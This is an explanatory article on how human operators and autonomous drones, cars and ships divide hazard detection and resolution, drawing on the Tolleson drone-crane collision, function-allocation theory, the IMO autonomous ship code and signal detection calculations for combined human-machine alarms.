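# How operators and autonomous systems share the detection and resolution of hazards

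## Human-machine teams, hazards and the basic terms

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more partly autonomous machines that depend on each other to reach a common goal. Delivery drones, automated cars, ships, aircraft and mobile robots often work in such teams. The machine does most of the moving, and an operator, on board or at a distance, monitors, advises or controls it.

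A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm unless someone or something intervenes. Detection means noticing a hazard and recognising it as one in time to act. Resolution means choosing and carrying out the action that removes the hazard or avoids the harm. In a human-machine team, either the person or the machine may detect or resolve a hazard, though sometimes neither does.

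### A crane on a drone route

On 1 October 2025 two of Amazon's delivery drones hit a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The following account comes from a factual narrative by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), available on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The crane reached its jobsite at 05:30. At about 06:58 an Amazon ground crew did its morning rooftop scan of the area, one of two each day, and found no obstruction. The crane crew raised the boom between 07:30 and 08:00. The crane driver estimated that it was about 197 feet high when the first drone struck it. That drone, an MK30, left the delivery centre shortly after 09:47 and flew north, then east, at its planned height of about 200 feet. Its flight data end at 09:49:03, about 150 feet short of the crane.

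The crane driver felt the impact, stopped work and was assessing the strike when another MK30 flew into the same crane, at about 09:58 according to the entry for that aircraft in NTSB Reports (2025). The boom came down only after this second collision. One battery caught fire on the ground, and nobody was hurt.

At 06:58 the crane was already on site, but it became a hazard only when its boom rose. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* concludes from the timings that the morning scan ended before there was an obstacle to detect. The next scan was due around midday, and until then detection depended on the aircraft and whoever was watching it. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, cleared Amazon to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight, remote pilots replaced human observers along the route, and onboard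 equipment did most of the detecting and avoiding, according to FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*. The NTSB narrative does not explain why that equipment failed to steer the drone around the boom, or describe what a remote pilot saw or did. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) suggests either a failure in the autonomous systems or a gap in pre-flight planning, and the narrative leaves both possibilities open.

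The crane crew, who were outside the team, resolved the hazard by lowering the boom. Amazon paused its flights and said it would resume them two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). It also added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The nine minutes between the impacts are perhaps the most instructive part, because the crane driver's discovery came too late to count as detection for the first drone but in time for the second. The first flight took 99 seconds from departure to the crane. If the second drone was outbound on a similar leg, it left about seven minutes after the first collision. By then the crane driver, who was a mile and a quarter away and had no part in the drone operation, knew something that could have kept it on the ground.

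### Handovers, design limits and safe stops

A handover is the transfer of a task between machine and operator, in either direction. The Tolleson narrative contains none, but an operating manual from the drone delivery company DroneUp describes a clear one. When the aircraft reaches its delivery altitude, its status on the ground control screen changes to "Delivering". The aircraft then waits for a few moments while the remote pilot judges whether the ground is clear. The pilot has to check the video and confirm that no person, car, animal, tree, pool or building lies within 16 feet of the delivery point. If something blocks the descent, the pilot commands a return to home, which overrides the delivery and gives the flying back to the machine.

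The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated system to work. The term comes from automated driving, but drone rules have a similar concept. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a rule proposed in August 2025 for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Companies would need approval for the area in which they fly and would have to stay at or below 400 feet, ensure radio coverage and have procedures for losing contact with the drone. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported shortly before the deadline that the final version was due by 7 December 2026 and had been under regulatory review since July.

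Whether the Tolleson flight stayed inside its domain depends on how the domain is defined. The wind was calm, visibility was ten miles and the drone held its planned height, so the flight was inside any domain defined only by weather and altitude limits. If the domain also includes "no unmapped obstacle on the route", the drone had left it without anybody knowing. A condition offers little protection when neither the machine nor the operator can check it.

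When a system cannot continue, it should seek a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. A car can pull over, but a drone has to land. The FAA's *UAS Monthly Flight Reports User Guide* has a reporting category called "Land Now" for an immediate landing, commanded or automatic, that takes the aircraft out of the airspace. Some risk can remain, since a drone that lands immediately to avoid a helicopter may come down on a road.

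### What the person can see and do

People stand in four different relations to these machines, and the same person can move between them within a minute.

A controller steers the machine from moment to moment, as someone does when flying a camera drone by hand and correcting its path while watching the aircraft or its video. The controller usually notices trouble early, because the machine does nothing without a command, but can handle only one aircraft and has to watch it constantly.

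A supervisor oversees a machine that flies or drives itself and steps in when something looks wrong. The supervisor monitors the machine on screens and typically controls it with a few high-level commands, such as hold, return and land. The FAA's proposal includes such a role, the flight coordinator, who would oversee flights directly and intervene if necessary. The proposal's "operations supervisor" is a manager responsible for overall safety and security. One supervisor can oversee several aircraft, although the FAA would judge proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

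In remote assistance, which is narrower, a person gives advice or instructions from a distance while the vehicle continues to drive itself. For example, a driverless taxi that meets a closed lane may send camera images to an assistant, who confirms that it can go around. The assistant typically sees only the scene that prompted the request, and so may never see a hazard that the vehicle has not detected.

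Bystanders have no way to communicate with the machine, yet it can injure them. They sometimes have the best view of the hazard but the fewest ways to act on it. The crane driver was a bystander. So was a seven-year-old boy at a 2024 holiday light show in Orlando, who needed open-heart surgery after a falling drone struck him, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

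The drone industry disagrees about how much pilots of crewed aircraft should have to do for their own safety. Daleo reports in *Amazon Breaks From Commercial Drone Industry on Safety* that Amazon's drone unit left the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, over this issue. Amazon wants a rule that drones must detect crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The alliance considers the onboard equipment too expensive and not strictly necessary, and would rather require crewed aircraft to broadcast at low altitude. That would make passing pilots partly responsible for detection. Neither proposal would have helped with a crane, which is not an aircraft and has no transmitter.

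### Tool, team member, teammate

In a human-machine team, people and machines work interdependently towards a collective goal, and the machine can perform its role with some operational independence. This description comes from *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA-led paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues on electric aircraft that take off vertically. Many machines that have operators do not form a team with them. A hand-steered drone, for example, lacks the operational independence. A robot that shares a building with people is not in a team with them either if neither needs anything from the other.

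Amazon's drones meet all the conditions, at least modestly. They fly their routes without anyone steering. They depend on people and planning software to route them around known obstacles, and the people depend on the drones to avoid any that have appeared since the route was planned. Although only the people can be said to care about the goal, both work towards delivering parcels without causing harm.

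A highly automated machine, one that does much of the sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting, is not necessarily a teammate. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. A pilot sets heading and altitude on the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, and trusts it because its behaviour is rigid and easy to verify. The same pilot would hesitate to fly a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases, but the wingman has to choose its own actions in situations nobody specified beforehand, and the pilot has to believe it will help when needed.

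Lyons and colleagues think it is useful to regard an autonomous system as a teammate, because research on human teams has taught us more about cooperation than a century of machine automation has. Members of good teams share an understanding of the task and of each other's roles, and they offer information before anyone asks for it. Lyons and colleagues expect the same to hold for people working with autonomous machines. Their review cites an experiment in which compliance with a route planner's proposals doubled once participants could see the reasons for re-routing a drone. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, go further and urge people to stop seeing AI as a tool and see it as "a genuine teammate". They reviewed 104 empirical studies and concluded that teaming works best when the design helps people and machines coordinate over time, beyond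 dividing up the functions. That conclusion is plausible, though they did not formally appraise the quality of the individual studies. The 104 studies do not test the advice about teammates, which appears in the introduction with a citation to earlier work.

One objection to calling a machine a teammate is that current machines are not capable enough. On the account that Neogi and colleagues adopt, a teammate needs to scan its environment, analyse it, decide and learn from what happens, to a degree that "exceeds current systems". They treat research on human teams as one part of a foundation, and warn that the findings will not transfer one to one. Another objection concerns responsibility. Aviation rules assume that the aircraft is a tool of pilots who answer for its safe operation. Unlike a human co-pilot, a drone cannot answer for a mistake or lose a licence over it. Calling the machine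 a teammate may suggest that it shares the blame, but it has only authority, which is permission to perform a function. Responsibility, which is being answerable for the outcome, stays with a person. Kargarnovin and colleagues themselves mention studies in which people showed bias towards AI teammates when assigning blame for failures in games.

The two camps are closer than their vocabulary suggests, since both want machines that communicate well. The route-planner result supports showing operators a machine's reasons, whatever the machine is called. The danger is in treating a finding about human crews as a description of the equipment. "Members volunteer what they know" is a sensible design requirement for a fleet of drones, but it would have been a badly wrong assumption about the fleet at Tolleson. "Team" is the safer word, provided it refers only to the arrangement and not to the machine's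 abilities. Usage varies, so a product's label is a poor guide to how much the machine can do alone. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "human-machine teaming" for low to medium autonomy and "human-autonomy teaming" for high autonomy.

### Why the parts can pass and the team fail

Engineers have traditionally analysed the machine and its crew separately. According to Neogi and colleagues, a hazard analysis in aircraft certification states how the crew should respond to each failure, and a separate human factors team does the work that supports those statements. Crews do not always react as designers anticipate. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the authorities asked two standards committees, one for each discipline, to address this problem.

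A deeper limitation of separate analysis is that an accident can happen without a broken part. The NTSB investigated a collision between a camera drone and a balloon and found no relevant mechanical or software problem. The drone's tracking function occasionally lost its lock on the balloon, which was not unexpected, and the app correctly warned the drone pilot. Because the drone "operated as expected at all times", it would have passed a test of the machine alone.

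The Tolleson collision supports a fuller version of the argument if we suppose that the drone's onboard equipment met its specification, because the specification covered aircraft and not crane booms. The NTSB narrative does not settle this. The ground crew scanned at its normal time and reported what was there, and the drone flew the planned route at the planned height. On that supposition, every part did its job and the drone still hit the crane. The fault would lie in an assumption that belonged to none of the parts, that nothing tall would appear between scans, although a crew needs only half an hour to put up a crane.

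A simulation by a Penn State group, summarised by Neogi and colleagues, supports this. It modelled a day of drone deliveries with five vehicles and 60 flights, in which one vehicle had a degraded battery. Whether the team caught the fault varied significantly with who had which information and when the check took place. No form of monitoring was perfect. The study did not test real operators, but it shows why one cannot infer a team's detection rate from the quality of its members.

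### Three questions for a risk analysis

A risk analysis of the whole team asks whether the team coordinates, what happens when the machine fails, and which human errors to expect.

Coordination concerns commands and information that are each sound but dangerous in combination. The basic unit is the unsafe control action, a command that leads to a hazard because it is wrongly given, withheld, mistimed or prolonged. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic method for identifying these actions. Sending a drone towards a crane that has already brought down another drone is an unsafe control action, even if everybody involved followed procedure.

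Machine failure matters most when it is silent, meaning the operator gets no alert. Even with an alert, the operator may have to improvise. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. A design that removes the operator's means of improvising has to provide another way to handle such malfunctions.

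A foreseeable human error is a mistake or misuse that designers can expect from ordinary behaviour with the system. At the Orlando show, the flight area was 59 feet out of position, closer to the spectators, and the pilot had not updated the geofence, the virtual boundary that the drones must not cross. He continued the show after losing control of 43 drones, and told investigators that intervening could have created further hazards. He had flown about 300 shows, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. He later said that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference, which points to time pressure. Time pressure is a typical performance shaping factor, meaning a condition, such as workload or interface quality, that changes the probability of error. The company now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists and locked flight settings.

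The three questions overlap in practice. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reported that the FAA opened an investigation in November 2026 after an Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit. Amazon says its planning software draws routes around known obstacles, including power lines, and onboard sensing and remote oversight are meant to provide further protection. Dependence, the tendency of one safeguard to fail when another has failed, makes the chance that all of them fail higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities. For example, if the planning software and the operator's display use the same map, a cable missing from that map will be missing from both.

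## Dividing detection and resolution between operator and machine

Before a vehicle drives or flies itself, its designers have to decide whether the operator or the machine will detect hazards, and which will resolve them. Human factors specialists call this function allocation. The oldest method compares what people and machines do well, and most later methods were developed because people were dissatisfied with it.

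### The Fitts list

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) planned research for the future of American air traffic control. The ten psychologists asked, among other things, how to divide the work between people and machines. Part of their answer was a list of 11 statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

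Six of the statements describe what people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. The other five describe what machines did better: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever party does it better. If there were an obstacle on the road, the person would spot it and judge what to do, and the machine would work the brakes.

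Some entries in Fitts's list of what humans and machines each do better are out of date. Fitts and his colleagues judged humans better at detecting faint signals and reasoning inductively, but radar can pick up an obstacle at night that no driver would see, and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. They expected such changes and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

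Correcting an outdated entry in the list is easier than answering critics who object to the comparison itself. Dekker and Woods, as summarised by de Winter and Dodou, deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. They argue that a computer that takes over a task changes the work that remains as well as filling a human gap. An operator who used to watch the road and now waits for an alarm has a different job and can go wrong in different ways. The list also has no category for tasks that people and computers both do badly, such as telling from a distance whether a dark patch on the road is a puddle or a hole.

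Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading", but De Winter and Dodou defend the list. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, that engineers automate what machines do better, and they cite a 1997 review that found it was still the most widely used allocation technique among practitioners. However, they treat the list as a theory that explains decisions engineers have already made, and explicitly not as a guide to new ones, so it offers little help to someone designing a new vehicle.

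### Four stages with separate settings

The 1951 report distinguished several degrees of automation, from fully automatic control to human control with good displays. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension by dividing any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For hazards, the first two stages make up detection and the last two make up resolution. The designer sets the degree of automation separately for each stage, so it can differ between stages in the same vehicle.

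"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes judging each level of automation first by its effects on the operator, such as workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a well-known ten-level scale for the deciding stage, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. After that, the operator hears about the action only on request (level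 8), only if the computer decides to report it (level 9), or not at all (level 10).

The experiment by Rebensky and colleagues shows why the stages need separate settings. Participants worked with four simulated drones on a reconnaissance mission and had to classify soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the "manual" condition they classified every soldier without help, but the drones still found the soldiers, so the task was manual only from the interpreting stage onwards. In the "advice" condition a drone suggested a classification, and in "consent" it filled one in for the participant to confirm or change. In "veto" the drone marked the target itself and the participant could correct the mark.

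That last condition corresponds to level 7, although its name suggests level 6. The difference matters little for a label on a map, which a person can correct a minute later, but it matters a great deal for a collision.

Suppose a self-driving vehicle is approaching an obstacle in the road while an operator in a control room supervises it and several other vehicles. The table lists five ways to divide detection and resolution between the operator and the vehicle.

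| Allocation | Sensing | Interpreting | Deciding | Acting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator detects and resolves | Operator, through the vehicle's cameras | Operator | Operator | Operator, by remote control | If the operator looks at another screen or the link fails, nobody reacts |
| Machine detects, operator resolves | Machine | Machine, which raises an alert | Operator | Operator, by remote control | The operator has to understand the scene from scratch while the vehicle closes in |
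| Machine proposes, operator consents (level 5) | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, operator approves | Machine | A late answer works like a refusal, and a busy operator may approve without looking |
| Machine resolves unless vetoed (level 6) | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless the operator objects in time | Machine | The veto period is either too short for a judgment or long enough to delay the manoeuvre |
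| Machine resolves and reports (level 7) | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | The operator learns of a wrong manoeuvre only after it has happened |

Consent and veto differ mainly in what happens if the operator does not respond. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre under veto but not under consent. The choice should therefore depend on whether acting wrongly or failing to act is the worse mistake. Braking for a harmless plastic bag is usually a minor mistake, so it makes sense to let the vehicle brake and report. Driving round the obstacle on the wrong side of the road can kill someone, so consent is better for that manoeuvre. One vehicle can use both settings for the same obstacle by stopping on its own and then requesting consent to go round.

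The vehicle also keeps moving during the veto period. At 10 metres per second, it travels 50 metres in five seconds, which may be more than the distance available.

In every row but the first, the operator's part begins after the machine detects something. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the operator receives no alert, proposal or report, and won't know about the obstacle unless they happen to be watching.

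Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance improved most at middle levels of automation, where the machine asks for consent. They also cite advice to automate sensing and interpreting heavily but to keep deciding and acting at lower levels of automation when mistakes would be serious. One reason is that operators recover less well from a failure when automation has left them out of the decisions. The advice suits identifying soldiers, where the worst outcome is a wrong action. It is less convincing for an obstacle thirty metres ahead, because braking too late can be as bad as braking wrongly.

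### What each party needs from the other

A table like the one above assigns every stage an owner but does not show what the owner needs in order to do the job. Interdependence analysis starts with those needs. Its best-known version is coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014.

The analyst first breaks the task into small parts and lists the abilities each part requires. For each part, the analyst records whether a given party can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, can only contribute, or cannot do it at all. The analyst then records whether support from the other party could make the work faster, make it more reliable, or be indispensable. The answers lead to design requirements for what each party must be able to observe about the other, what it must be able to predict, and what it must be able to direct.

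With the obstacle, the parts come out quite differently:

- Emergency braking: the vehicle can do this alone. A remote operator can hardly help, since the video and the command both take time to travel, so any backup has to be on board.
- Telling a plastic bag from a rock: the vehicle gets this right most of the time. The operator can make it more reliable, but only with a clear picture, the distance and the vehicle's own classification.
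- Crossing a solid line to get past: the vehicle needs permission. The operator needs a view of oncoming traffic and a command for "go round" that the vehicle can carry out.

The same exercise for the Tolleson drone route would have included a row for obstacles that appear between rooftop scans, which would have raised the question of who could report them.

Neogi and colleagues give a further reason for looking at the links between tasks. They argue that lists of strengths cover the human or the machine but neglect the two together. They want designers to give tasks to the machine in ways that preserve people's ability to cope with the unexpected, and they accept that this may conflict with what a Fitts-style comparison recommends. For example, such a comparison would give the machine the routine work of reading out a vehicle's position at regular intervals, but doing that work may be what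 keeps the operator aware of where the vehicle is.

Dekker and Woods would go further and drop the question of who does what, so that designers concentrate on making automated systems good team players. That seems too strong because, as de Winter and Dodou point out, theories of partnership do not establish whether an engineer should automate a particular function. Someone still has to decide whether the software can control the brakes. Interdependence analysis works better as a check on a proposed allocation than as a replacement for one. The evidence for it is also fairly thin. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, analysed 17 studies in depth, and the only one they cite for coactive design is a dissertation on search and rescue.

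### Allocations that change during the operation

The allocations described so far stay the same throughout a trip. An adaptive allocation changes with the operator's workload or with conditions. An operator supervising one vehicle on a quiet road can reasonably approve each manoeuvre. If three other vehicles then need help at the same time, the system might let the first vehicle go round obstacles unless the operator vetoes it, and return to requiring consent once the other three no longer need help.

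To do this, the system needs a measure of workload, a rule for switching and a way of telling the operator that it has switched. All three are difficult. De Winter and Dodou describe a system by Wu and colleagues that estimated a car driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road, and delayed messages from the car's other systems accordingly. De Winter and Dodou doubt that such calculations work outside the laboratory, where many other things affect the driver.

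Begum and Aqlan describe an automatic task manager that moves work between people and machines according to workload and performance, and a mathematical framework that also accounts for the operator's trust. Researchers tested both in simulation. This is a reasonable start, but simulated operators do not become confused about who is in charge, as real operators can.

Confusion about the switch is the main risk. The switch comes when the operator is busiest and so least likely to notice it. An operator who still believes that silence means "do not go round" may then stay silent while the vehicle goes round. An unclear switch can also leave both the operator and the vehicle in charge, or neither. Rebensky and colleagues say that designers typically overlook how people adapt when the level of autonomy changes during a mission.

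Switching control based on conditions that everybody can see is simpler. For example, a ship might leave harbour under its crew's control and change to autonomous navigation in open water. The crew can read the rule in advance, so they can predict when the change will come.

### Authority without responsibility

Whatever the method, allocating a function determines who has authority over it but not necessarily who is responsible for it. Neogi and colleagues describe an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one party is authorized to perform an activity but another is responsible for its outcome. Such mismatches become more common as machines take over people's work, because people usually remain responsible for it.

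Each mismatch creates a monitoring task. Suppose the vehicle may brake and steer round obstacles on its own, but the operator answers for any collision. The operator can meet that responsibility only by checking that the vehicle brakes and steers properly. This requires information about what the vehicle has detected and will do next, enough time to judge it, and some means of stepping in. A simple allocation table shows none of these requirements. An operator who answers for collisions needs more than the reports implied by an entry such as "Machine resolves and reports", because those reports arrive after the vehicle has acted.

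An operator with five vehicles that have each taken over three functions has fifteen functions to monitor. This extra work is one reason why automation can save less labour than its designers expect.

Neogi and colleagues give the example of an automated hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. The mode was a response to studies that found these aircraft hard to control in the transition from flying on their wings to vertical lift. It could engage automatically below a certain speed, or slow the aircraft at a set rate or to a set point. Some of these versions solve the control problem but affect the pilot's awareness of what the aircraft is doing, and the pilot has to check the displays frequently to stay safe.

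Designers and regulators can reduce the mismatch by giving the machine less authority or by making someone else, such as the manufacturer, answerable for the function. Otherwise, they have to make the monitoring feasible, which depends partly on whether people are bad at monitoring by nature.

Neogi and colleagues say that the Fitts report called people poor passive monitors, not poor monitors in general. The report is less clear on this point. In its foreword, the committee chairman Morris Viteles mentions the view that "men are extremely poor monitors of machines", without the word "passive", and adds that readers may question it. But the recommendations that de Winter and Dodou quote support Neogi and colleagues' reading. Fitts and colleagues wanted operators in future air traffic control to have active roles, because activity keeps people alert and aware of the situation. That advice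 would make little sense if people monitored equally badly in active and passive roles.

The strongest objection to fixed lists is that poor human monitoring may be due to a particular screen or job. If an operator misses an obstacle on one of twelve small video images, the screen layout may be as much at fault as the operator's vigilance. Neogi and colleagues ask designers to separate fundamental limits of human cognition from poor performance caused by badly matched tools, tasks and surroundings. One fundamental limit is that nobody can look at twelve images at once. A designer can still show the operator the one image that matters, or have the operator make regular decisions instead of waiting for a rare alarm.

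### The SAE driving levels

Rules and standards determine much of the allocation before anyone designs a particular vehicle. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in J3016. At level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, but the driver must watch the road and respond to whatever is on it. At level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, including detecting obstacles, and a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4, the system also handles its own failures and the limits of its domain by reaching a minimal risk condition without human help. A level 5 system does the same without a restricted domain.

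The car takes over detecting obstacles from the driver at level 3, and at level 4 it also takes over responding when the automated driving system fails or reaches its limits.

At Level 2, the car has the authority to steer and brake, but the driver is responsible for how it does so and therefore has to monitor it continuously. At Level 3, the driver doesn't have to monitor the system while it is driving, but must still be ready to take over. The driver may look away from the road but may not, for example, go to sleep.

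The levels describe sustained driving, so they are a poor guide to what happens with a single obstacle. A car whose only assistance is automatic emergency braking counts as level 0, yet it may detect an obstacle and brake without asking anybody, which is close to "machine resolves and reports". Level 4 also does not determine what a remote assistant does, since two driverless taxi services at that level can give their assistants quite different powers.

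### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, divides work between operator and machine by function rather than by level. It adopted its International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships at a committee session from 13 to 22 May 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument. It applies to cargo ships, with exceptions such as high-speed craft and government ships on non-commercial service.

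Binding rules are some years away. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a working group will start in December 2026 on a framework for an experience-building phase, and work on a mandatory code will follow in 2028. IMO expects to adopt the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments can test and change the allocations.

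The full text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. These match the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens almost word for word. The term is broader than in STPA, where a control action is a command. For each mode of operation, the ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs them, who supervises them and from where. A summary of the allocation goes into the record that accompanies the ship's safety certificate.

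Supervision therefore has its own entry, which is unusual and useful, because a designer who assigns collision avoidance to the software must also record who monitors the software. IMO also recognises that the monitoring task grows as ships are added. If a government has approved a control centre's operators for one ship and the company adds a second, the approval may need another review.

The degree of automation can differ between functions on the same ship. The navigation system may draw up a voyage plan but should not be able to use or modify it until the master has approved it, which is consent, or level 5. The provisions on collision avoidance include no such approval step. They call for timely decisions on course and speed based on the assessed risk, and a separate provision calls for a simple, independent override that works immediately. This difference makes sense because a master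 has time to read a voyage plan but may not have time to approve a turn.

One human master is responsible for the ship at any given time, in every mode of operation, and should have the means to intervene. The master may sit in a control centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. When command passes to a new master, they should have enough time to become familiar with the situation before taking responsibility.

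Under the code, software may do the navigating while the master answers for it, so authority and responsibility are permanently mismatched. IMO's solution is that crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operations should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". This is a demanding standard, and in 1951 Fitts and colleagues urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. IMO partly addresses this concern by adding that operators should have ample time and sufficient information, and that their watchkeeping duties should keep them attentive. But the code does not specify how much time is ample, and an operator may not have much when a collision is imminent.

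## Joint detection by two imperfect observers

In many of these systems, the operator and the machine look for the same hazards. For example, a driverless shuttle's sensors scan the road while a remote operator watches images from its cameras. Both make mistakes. How many hazards the team misses depends on how it combines their judgments and on whether the operator and the machine tend to miss the same hazards.

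### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how an observer, human or machine, tells hazards from harmless things when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the shuttle's software scores everything on the road by how much it resembles an obstacle, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A fallen branch usually scores higher than a shadow, but a thin branch in the rain may score lower than a sharp shadow. Because the scores overlap, no threshold separates branches from shadows perfectly.

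If there is a hazard, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no hazard, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of hazards that trigger an alarm. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless encounters that trigger one. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates.

Sensitivity is the observer's ability to tell the two cases apart, wherever the threshold lies. If the scores for hazards and for harmless things form bell curves of equal width, sensitivity (written d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

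d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. According to Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, a d′ of 0 means guessing and a d′ of 5 means near-perfect performance. A second measure, c, locates the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the observer is reluctant to raise an alarm, and a negative c means the opposite.

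In an invented example, 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a hazard. The machine has a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 2%, so its d′ is 4.1 and its c is 0. The operator's rates are 90% and 5%, which give a d′ of 2.9 and a c of about 0.2. Engineers could cut the machine's misses from 2% to 0.5% by lowering its threshold, but without better sensors its false alarm rate would rise from 2% to about 6%.

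Hazards are so rare that fewer than one in twenty of the machine's alarms is real, even though its false alarm rate is only 2%. A million encounters contain 1,000 hazards, of which the machine detects 980. It also raises false alarms in 2% of the 999,000 harmless encounters, or 19,980 times.

### Three rules for combining two observers

The team can accept an alarm from either observer, require both to agree, or have one observer check the other. In the last case, the operator usually sees the machine's result first and then looks for themselves with a lower or higher threshold. In the formulas below, m stands for the machine, o for the operator working alone, a for the operator after an alarm from the machine, and s for the operator after silence from the machine.

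| Rule | Team hit rate | Team false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either may alarm | 1 − (1 − Hₘ)(1 − Hₒ) | 1 − (1 − Fₘ)(1 − Fₒ) |
| Both must agree | Hₘ × Hₒ | Fₘ × Fₒ |
| Operator checks the machine | Hₘ × Hₐ + (1 − Hₘ) × Hₛ | Fₘ × Fₐ + (1 − Fₘ) × Fₛ |

The formulas for "either" and "both" hold only if the errors are independent, meaning that the operator is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the machine has missed it. On that assumption, "either" misses 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of hazards, and "both" misses 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%.

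The checking rule needs two more thresholds. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives a formula for the optimal ones. The operator's threshold should move by ln(β)/d′ from the neutral point, where d′ is the operator's own sensitivity and β is the odds against a hazard given the machine's output. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is instead 999 times as bad, which exactly offsets the rarity of hazards in the example, the operator should need little evidence of a hazard after an alarm (hit rate 99.7%, false alarm rate 45%) and strong evidence after silence (hit rate 55%, false alarm rate 0.3%).

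These are the results for a million encounters:

| Who raises the alarm | Hazards missed, of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 20 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| Operator alone | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Either | 2 | 68,931 | 1.4% |
| Both | 118 | 999 | 47% |
| Operator checks the machine | about 12 | about 11,500 | 7.9% |

The "either" rule detects 18 more hazards than the machine alone but produces 48,951 more false alarms, or about 2,700 for each extra hazard. That may be acceptable if the response to an alarm is to slow down for a moment, but not if it is an emergency stop on a motorway. The "both" rule suits actions that are dangerous in themselves because it almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses more hazards than either observer alone.

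Checking produces fewer errors of both kinds than the machine alone. However, the operator has to look at every encounter, including those where the machine is silent, and move their threshold by the right amount each time. If the operator looks only when the machine raises an alarm and may then dismiss it, nobody catches the machine's misses. If the operator also keeps their usual threshold, this arrangement is the "both" rule, which misses 118 hazards, even if the designers think of the operator as a backup.

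### When both miss the same hazard

The 0.2% for "either" depends on independence. The general formula for the chance that both miss is:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(operator misses, given that the machine has missed)

Suppose the operator still misses 10% of all hazards but misses half of those that the machine misses. The team then misses 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of hazards, or ten in 1,000 instead of two. A correlation of only about 0.19 between the operator's and the machine's errors is enough to produce this fivefold increase.

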